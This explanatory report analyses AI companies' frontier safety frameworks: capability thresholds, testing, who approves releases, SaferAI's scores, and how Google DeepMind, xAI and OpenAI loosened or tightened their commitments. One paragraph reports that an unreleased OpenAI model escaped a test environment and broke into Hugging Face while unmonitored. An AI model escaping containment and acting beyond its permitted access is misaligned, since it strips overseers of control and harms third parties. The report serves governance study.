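# Weaknesses of company-written frontier safety frameworks: self-revision, vague thresholds and commercial pressure

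## What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes about its most capable models. In it, the company describes the severe harms that concern it, how it will test each model for abilities that could cause them, and what it will do if a model has one of those abilities. "Frontier" is the industry's word for models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

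Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (2023) addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same figures. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, surveyed company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that companies most often consider three routes to such harm: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

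Most frameworks take the form of what people in the field call if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer, describes the form roughly as a commitment that if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and will delay development or deployment (making the model available to users) for as long as that takes. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Someone who expects dangerous models soon also expects the protections soon, while a sceptic expects the company to pay for some tests and little else.

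### One model, five steps

Suppose a company is developing a language model called Heron. Heron and its test results are invented, but the steps follow the published frameworks.

The company begins by writing a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Its staff pick a way in which Heron could do grave harm, here by advising a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon, and describe the point at which the advice would be too good. Many thresholds are based on uplift, which means how much more a person can do with the model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search. The choice of alternative matters because a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift over the textbook. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. In 2023, Anthropic used search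 engines and textbooks for comparison and expressly excluded other companies' language models. Heron's developer settles on "significant uplift over internet search for a novice who is trying to make a known biological weapon".

This sentence does not specify how much risk the company accepts. That would require a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Aviation regulators set limits of this kind, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do so because aircraft have a long record of failures, which frontier AI lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore defends capability thresholds as a workable compromise in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), since developers can measure what a model does more easily than they can estimate the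 harm that will follow. The Forum also concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures above are not full risk tolerances either, because they specify a severity of harm but no probability.

Next the company tests Heron. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices Heron, basic equipment and the internet, give a second group everything except Heron, ask both to make and release a weapon, and compare how many succeed. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert play a future model, to learn where novices most need help. Far more often, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is quick. Answering questions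 is much easier for the model than guiding someone through the real work, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be of much use to a weapon-maker, but one that does well may not be useful either.

Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance through careful prompting, extra training and access to tools, which is called elicitation. Without it, a model may look harmless in the test but prove more capable when a determined user works with it. Some companies also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

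Heron answers the biology questions as well as specialists do. In a laboratory trial, novices with Heron get further than novices without it, but the groups are so small that chance could explain the gap.

The company must now make a determination, its formal judgement that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold. Heron's results support neither answer well, so its developer makes a precautionary designation, meaning that it treats the model as if it had reached the threshold because it cannot rule this out. Real developers have had to do the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), looking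 back on two and a half years of its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument from those tests that the risk was high.

That obliges the company to apply safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of Heron. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, programs that check questions and answers and block the ones about weapons. It then hires specialists to attack the protected model, an exercise called red-teaming. They look for jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its restrictions. The company should count the protection as sufficient only if the specialists fail.

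Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can train the refusals away, so protection against jailbreaks does little if the weights are easy to steal. At the corresponding level of its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for security that would make criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the weights and make theft expensive even for states.

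How strong a model's safeguards need to be may also depend on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists, including competitors' models. If a rival already sells a model that helps weapon-makers as much as Heron does, Heron's marginal risk shrinks, although its uplift over internet search stays the same.

Last, the company decides whether to release Heron to customers, which it does if the safeguards withstand the attacks. If they fail, a company with a pause commitment has to hold Heron back. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards are not ready. These commitments vary in scope. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient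 at Critical, and it committed to halt further development at that level until it had.

The company publishes a system card with the release, in which it reports its tests and safety decisions for that model. Since 2026, Anthropic has also published Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. An outside assessor, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims, may contribute at several points. But for Heron, the company itself worded the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results, picked the safeguards and approved the release.

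### From one policy to twelve

The research group ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September of that year and thanked the group in it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, no company had published a policy of this kind before.

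Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, but promised to write the tests for that level before it trained its first ASL-3 model. The higher levels described systems that nobody had built, unlike biosafety levels, which can list existing pathogens, and Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing training whenever its ability to build models outran its ability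 to make them safe.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the 27-page framework used a matrix to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would further develop only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind had its own framework by May 2024. Its first version listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards but did not specify which safeguards applied at which level, so the company would choose its response case by case.

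No law required companies to write these frameworks. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive argued that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a specific dangerous skill, so developers need a way to watch for such skills and a plan for responding. He offered Anthropic's policy as a prototype for regulation. Anthropic later said it had also hoped the policy would force its teams to finish safeguards on time and draw competitors into a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

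Governments took up the idea within a year. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. On thresholds the signatories accepted fairly specific duties:

- to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them, and to monitor how close a model is to them;
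- to explain how they arrived at the thresholds, and to give specific examples of situations that would be intolerable;
- to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate";
- to define thresholds in such a way that someone can assess whether a model has breached them.

The companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all, "in the extreme", if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But the commitments give them a good deal of discretion. A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which the model is used, or other factors, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it gives its reasons publicly. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them.

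Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these companies were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) were not on the list, ten months after the deadline. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks from some developers, but Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

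### What the frameworks have in common

METR searched the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | What it means | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight of whether the company follows its policy | 12 |
| Update policy | Provision for revising the framework | 12 |
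| Security for model weights | Protection against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will not release a model | 9 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 8 |
| Elicitation | Effort to find a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

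Every company kept the ability to change its framework. A third set no conditions under which they would stop developing a model, and five did not commit to testing for a model's full capabilities. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, although the Frontier Model Forum had stated in a February 2025 brief that all safety frameworks establish thresholds in advance. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments, but METR also found no conditions for halting in its framework.

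It is also hard to tell from METR's count how demanding each element is. Magic, a small developer of coding models, set one of its cyberattack thresholds at the point where a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. xAI's criterion for biology and chemistry is that its model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This measures how often the model complies, which depends on its safeguards, and not what it could do without them. METR counts both companies as having capability thresholds. The count is also partly out of date, because it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with one that dropped its earlier commitment to pause.

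### Where the objections apply

Critics make three main objections, each of which bears on a different step in Heron's path to release.

- Self-revision affects the writing of thresholds: the company that sets a threshold can also rewrite it, even when one of its own models is about to reach it.
- Vagueness affects the determination: terms such as "significant uplift" have no agreed measure, so the outcome depends on the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model.
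- Commercial pressure affects testing: a company that fears a rival's launch has a reason to give its testers less time.

The weaknesses that critics identify can also make one another worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. A company can then release a model more quickly or to more people and still claim to meet much the same commitments as its competitors. If one company adopts a weaker trigger for its safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it.

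## Who makes the decisions under a framework

In a real company, specialists assess a model like Heron, executives approve its release, and a board can sometimes overrule the executives. Who does which job matters most when the test results are ambiguous, as Heron's were, because an executive who has promised customers a launch date has a reason to read such results as reassuring.

### OpenAI

OpenAI set out its procedure in version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025. Staff write up a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a group of leaders from across the company. The group assesses the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It then advises the company's executives on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our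 Preparedness Framework*.

The executives, whom OpenAI calls Leadership, can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that two further clauses widen this discretion. One makes Leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and the other allows Leadership to decide without the group's participation. The group can therefore object in writing, but it cannot stop a release.

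The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above Leadership. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This is a real power on paper, and few of the other companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues have anything similar. But the wording only allows the committee to review decisions and doesn't require it to approve them in advance.

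The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this in a statement now at the top of The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on each kind of risk. OpenAI adds that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

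The Next Web gives arguments for and against placing risk assessors inside product teams. A specialist who works beside the engineers may get a problem fixed, whereas colleagues may file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. However, the assessors now work inside the teams that ship the product, and no single team sees all the risks together. A shared head of safety partly addresses the lack of an overall view but does little about the assessors' position inside the product teams.

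OpenAI also announced a rewrite of the framework itself on 18 August 2026, with outside organisations taking part, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The month before, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's own estimate of the model's abilities had therefore determined how closely the company monitored it.

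Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI still referred to the April 2025 framework in *Path to Astra*, where it made its first determination that a model had reached a Critical threshold. The model was Astra, and the threshold concerned cyberattacks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post from 18 November, describes a safety review at each step from training to internal use to public release. It states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The summary of version 2 states without qualification that the group reviews both reports. "May be" could be loose phrasing, or it could mean that some determinations now bypass the group.

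### Anthropic

Anthropic is more specific about who decides. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, in-house specialists assess the risks of the company's models and draft the Risk Report. Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead.

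The same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it. The officer also oversees whether teams have the resources to follow the policy and receives staff reports of violations. Anthropic's staff can instead report violations, anonymously if they wish, to at least one executive who is not the officer's subordinate, and they can take complaints about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

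The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The one exception is when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, in which case the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

This check is stricter than OpenAI's because the approval is compulsory, but it applies only to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and not with each new model. Anthropic also does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a "major role". Presumably the officer does, since the officer interprets the policy.

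In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It cannot veto changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer propose and the board approves after consulting the Trust. The board does not have to vote on ordinary releases under the policy, and it does not approve the tests. In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from having the board approve tests, saying that its most accurate ones changed too often for approval in advance.

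Employees provide another check. Anthropic must show the full Risk Report to at least 200 of them, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Before July 2026, it had to give the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed this requirement because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, but all staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions.

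### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind discloses much less. It named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework but replaced the names with "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0, from September 2025, as Stelling and colleagues record. Outsiders cannot tell from this phrase who the members are, whether they are also responsible for Google's products, or whether anyone can overrule them.

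Possibly only the wording changed and the same councils still meet. Google DeepMind also describes how it makes development and deployment decisions in enough detail that Stelling and colleagues gave it a middling score on that point. But if the company released a model against its own experts' advice, outsiders could not tell from the framework who had made the decision.

### Why other industries separate the roles

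In industries such as aviation and banking, companies commonly separate the people who assess a risk from those who decide whether to take it. Risk managers call the people who run the business and make its decisions the first line, and those who advise and challenge them the second line. Internal auditors, who are independent of the people they check, examine whether the procedures work.

Stelling and colleagues explain that the separation is meant to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Managers can still accept a risk, but only after someone with less at stake in the launch has written down how large it is. Suppose that Heron's laboratory trial comes back inconclusive three days before the launch. A launch manager who also interprets the trial may never record the doubt. If a separate risk officer interprets it, the manager has to overrule a written objection that the board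 or an auditor can find later.

OpenAI has part of this structure, since its Safety Advisory Group recommends and its Leadership decides. But the group consists of company leaders, and Leadership can act without it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to. Under the current policy, the officer approves deployment decisions alongside the chief executive, which is first-line work. Anthropic therefore has a senior person who knows the risks well, but no separate person whose job is to object.

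### How the twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, studied how far the frameworks match the practices of older high-risk industries. They took the twelve frameworks that METR had surveyed and scored each on 65 criteria.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds and describes possible harms. Risk analysis covers the level of risk it accepts and the measurable signs that should trigger a response. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

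A score of 0% means the company does not mention the matter, 50% means it addresses it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means nothing is missing. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for each score.

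| Company | Overall | Governance | Identification | Analysis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
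| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Imaginary company with every best practice | 54% | 75% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Anthropic's figures refer to version 2.2 of its policy, because the company issued version 3 after the scoring ended. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to be careful with that one result.

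The last row shows a hypothetical company. The researchers gave it the highest score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each of the 65 criteria, then combined these scores using the normal weights. On four of the governance criteria, for example, OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group, G42 90% for a management committee on risk, Anthropic 75% for its risk officer and Microsoft 50% for internal audit. A company that copied all four would average 76% on these criteria if they counted equally. OpenAI averages 22.5% on the same four, because it scored zero on the other three, and Anthropic averages 27.5%.

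The 54% figure is good evidence that companies could promise more, because at least one company has already published each provision it counts. It is weaker evidence that a single company could carry out all those provisions. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the researchers regard as leading (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues note that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish, because it faces less pressure to act on them.

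### The governance results

Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse on whether anyone independent can question the decision.

- **Risk officer.** The median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for roles that resemble a risk officer's. The other eight companies scored nothing.
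- **Internal audit.** Seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft's 50% was the highest score, and even there the researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only whether staff had followed procedure.
- **Board oversight.** OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% for giving a board committee a defined role. Anthropic scored 25%, because its board receives the reports but has no dedicated risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less.

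Anthropic did better on two related points, scoring 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, which no other company clearly has, and 90% for protecting staff who speak up. OpenAI shared the top score on the power to challenge management, but it was only 50%, and the researchers noted the clause that lets Leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group.

Governance also has the widest gap between the median company and the imaginary one, at 55 percentage points, compared with 22 for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because AI companies can copy the risk officers, board committees and auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probability that a language model will contribute to a catastrophe. None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance in terms of probability and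 severity. A low score for governance is therefore more likely to reflect a company's choice than a lack of known methods, which may explain low scores for risk analysis.

### How much the scores can show

The study measures companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company with careful internal procedures scores badly if its framework is short. Good promises raise a company's score even if it breaks them. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (also called a system card). Google DeepMind's 12% for governance likewise shows that the company discloses little about its governance, but does not establish that it has little.

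The study scores documents more on whether they include a provision than on how good the provision is. A company earns credit for a clear capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to identify a dangerous model in time, and for hiring an auditor even if the auditor lacks the necessary expertise.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers evidence such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

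A company could also object to the benchmark, which comes from a 2025 proposal to adapt practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance to AI. Three of the study's six authors also worked on that proposal. Those industries developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are natural in a young field and that AI may need methods that do not yet exist. They reply that some harms from AI could be irreversible, in which case companies cannot wait to learn from accidents. That is a reason to aim high, but it does not show that a risk committee designed for a bank would catch a dangerous model.

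### Learning and accountability

Stelling and colleagues give the strongest answer to the low scores in the study itself, where they distinguish two purposes a framework can serve. The first is internal learning, in which a company writes down its current approach, tries it out and revises it as it finds out what works. Vague wording and postponed decisions can be sensible for this purpose, since a rigid promise could tie the company to a test or safeguard that turns out to be useless. The second is external accountability, for which regulators and the public need to know in advance what the company will do so they can check later whether it did.

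A framework that works well for the first purpose can fail at the second. Stelling and colleagues do not say which purpose companies should choose, but they find that current frameworks are better suited to learning. Lawmakers have begun to assume the other purpose. California, for example, can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but this penalty is difficult to apply if the developer has promised only to consider something.

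The defence that companies are still learning is persuasive for low scores on risk analysis, where a precise number might imply knowledge that companies don't have. It is much less persuasive for low scores on governance, because a company doesn't need new science to name the person who approves a release or to let an auditor examine the records. It can keep revising its tests without changing who has the right to decide.

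OpenAI and Anthropic both call their frameworks living documents, which fits the purpose of learning, but the companies have not claimed that learning is their only purpose. Anthropic also presents its governance measures as a way to promote "internal and external accountability", and OpenAI writes that it consults experts inside and outside the company partly to build confidence that it is keeping its commitments. Outsiders can therefore reasonably judge both companies on accountability as well as learning.

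## How Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI have revised their frameworks

California can fine developers who violate their own frameworks, but developers can also rewrite those frameworks. Critics expect companies to loosen promises that have become inconvenient. Companies reply that they have to correct mistakes in a field where nobody has much experience. Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI have each revised their frameworks at least once, and one OpenAI revision loosened some rules and tightened others.

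### How a revision happens

OpenAI uses the same process to change its framework as it does to approve a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year but does not have to change it. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to announce changes in advance or publish its reasons, although OpenAI did attach a change log with twelve entries, some of which give reasons.

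The original procedure was stricter in one respect. Under the December 2023 beta, a team at OpenAI that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it, though OpenAI would not necessarily have published the summary. Version 2 has no such requirement.

OpenAI has accepted a firmer rule for revising its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI promises to present any material changes to this document to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to publish them, with justifications, within 30 days. The promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

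Google DeepMind and xAI disclose less about their procedures. Google DeepMind leaves the review of changes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name. Stelling and colleagues scored both companies 10% on how clearly they describe their governance and found no change log or published rationale for the 2025 revisions they examined.

### Four kinds of weakening

A company can weaken its framework by removing a commitment, changing "will" to "may", deleting a number and leaving only an adjective, or dropping a whole category of risk.

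| Kind of weakening | Company and versions | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment removed | xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to have external red teams test safeguards | "May also provide" external red teams with unredacted publications |
| "Will" becomes "may" | Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and revised threat models | Safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
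| Number deleted | Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Risk category dropped | OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Persuasion is one of four tracked categories | OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework |

Each of these changes makes the company harder to check. Skipping outside red-teaming would have broken a promise in xAI's February framework, but the August framework no longer includes that promise. The word "may" has much the same effect in Google DeepMind's framework, because the company now complies whether or not it updates a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. When a number is removed from a threshold, the company and its critics can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether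 the model has crossed the threshold. Once a company drops a category, it no longer has to provide test results for it, though it may go on testing.

Weaker wording in a framework does not prove that the company's conduct has weakened. The Google DeepMind and xAI wording also comes from a single study, by Stelling and colleagues. They list only changes that lowered the two companies' scores, so their comparison does not show whether the same revisions improved other parts of the frameworks.

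### Google DeepMind: versions 2.0 and 3.0

The removed "2x" was part of the threshold for a model that speeds up AI research. It was only an example, so even version 2.0 left some room for judgement, but it gave outsiders a figure and a fixed period to compare against.

Suppose that, on some agreed measure, AI progress averaged 100 units a year in 2020–2024 and then rose to 150, 190 and 210 over the next three years. Under the old wording, progress passes the 2x mark in the third year. Under the new wording, someone who takes the previous year as the "historical rate" sees a rise of about 11% that year and may not call it substantial. Dropping the dates matters as much as dropping the number, because a baseline that moves with the trend can hide a gradual acceleration. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. Google DeepMind may have concluded that nobody can measure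 progress well enough to apply a 2x rule, which would be a good reason for it.

The company also made its other thresholds less specific. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, version 2.0 mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent". Version 3.0 refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", which could be a more exact test if outsiders knew the scenarios. For cyberattacks, the company replaced two separate thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one shared definition.

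Google DeepMind also loosened its rules for monitoring models after release. Version 2.0 listed what the company would use: incidents of misuse, continued testing, statistics from its monitoring and escalation systems, and updated threat models. Version 3.0 has only the phrase "post-market monitoring". It also lets the company consider competitors' models when deciding on a release.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that the company no longer names: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust & Compliance Council. It joined their names with "and/or", which left unclear which would act, but a journalist or regulator could still have asked a named council whether it had reviewed a decision.

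### xAI: February and August 2025

xAI's offer to share unredacted publications with outside red teams is a poor substitute for letting them test its safeguards. Someone who reads a full report can check xAI's reasoning, but learns about a weakness only if xAI's own testers found it and wrote it down. A red team that attacks the model can find weaknesses the company missed.

Stelling and colleagues found the same loosening in much of xAI's framework. Between February and August, xAI changed "would" to "may", and its commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify". It also changed its requirement for outside red teams from "qualified" to "vetted and qualified".

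The vetting requirement is easy to defend, because unredacted material about weapons could be dangerous if misused. The change on law enforcement is harder to explain as something xAI learned. Perhaps the company worried about having to report false alarms, but it could have exempted those and otherwise kept the duty to report.

### OpenAI: the 2023 beta and version 2

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented version 2 as stronger, with a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stricter requirements for reducing them. In the framework itself, OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision. More capable models would need safeguards that take longer to plan, more frequent releases required tests it could run quickly, the growing number of developers made sharing methods important, and the company had another year of experience.

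#### Persuasion

In the beta, a model reached the High level for persuasion if its content was as effective as a "country-wide change agent". It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, arguing that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions and that the risk does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It now relies on a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave.

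The definition does not fully explain why version 2 stopped tracking persuasion. The beta used a very similar definition, yet OpenAI included persuasion because a model at Critical would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Version 2 added five explicit criteria for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI does not say which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet.

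In his commentary on the revision, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz also rejects the argument about society. He agrees that persuasion needs a response from society but does not think this relieves OpenAI of its own responsibility. As a middle course, OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the "Research Categories" that version 2 created for risks it wants to study but does not yet track, as it did with nuclear and radiological weapons.

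OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, not when it must hold one back, so it cannot replace a capability threshold. When OpenAI revised the spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

A related risk has since returned in OpenAI's legal document, which lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, though it sets them for the other three risks in the document.

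#### Changes outside the log

OpenAI recorded the removal of persuasion in its change log. It also wrote there that it would give less priority to safety drills, in which staff rehearse an emergency, and rely more on continuous red-teaming. In 2023 it had planned to hold a drill at least once a year, partly to see how the company would respond under pressure from "our business or our culture".

The log covers only "key changes", however. Comparing the two texts reveals several other places where OpenAI loosened a rule:

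- **Audits.** In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2 it works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". It does require regular outside audits of its security.
- **Tests during training.** In 2023 OpenAI planned to test a model whenever its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Under version 2 it tests models before release, and during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.
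- **Reports to the board.** The beta provided for a monthly report to the board. Version 2 only lets the board's committee ask for reports.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** In 2023 a model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon was Critical. Under version 2 it would count only as High, so OpenAI would not have to halt development.

OpenAI also made at least one threshold stricter without listing the change. In the 2023 beta, a model could reach Critical for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2, from 2025, requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", a lower bar that triggers safeguards sooner. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, it described the model's abilities in terms close to the 2025 wording. Astra might not have met the 2023 wording, although under both versions a model can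 also reach Critical by devising and carrying out new attack strategies by itself.

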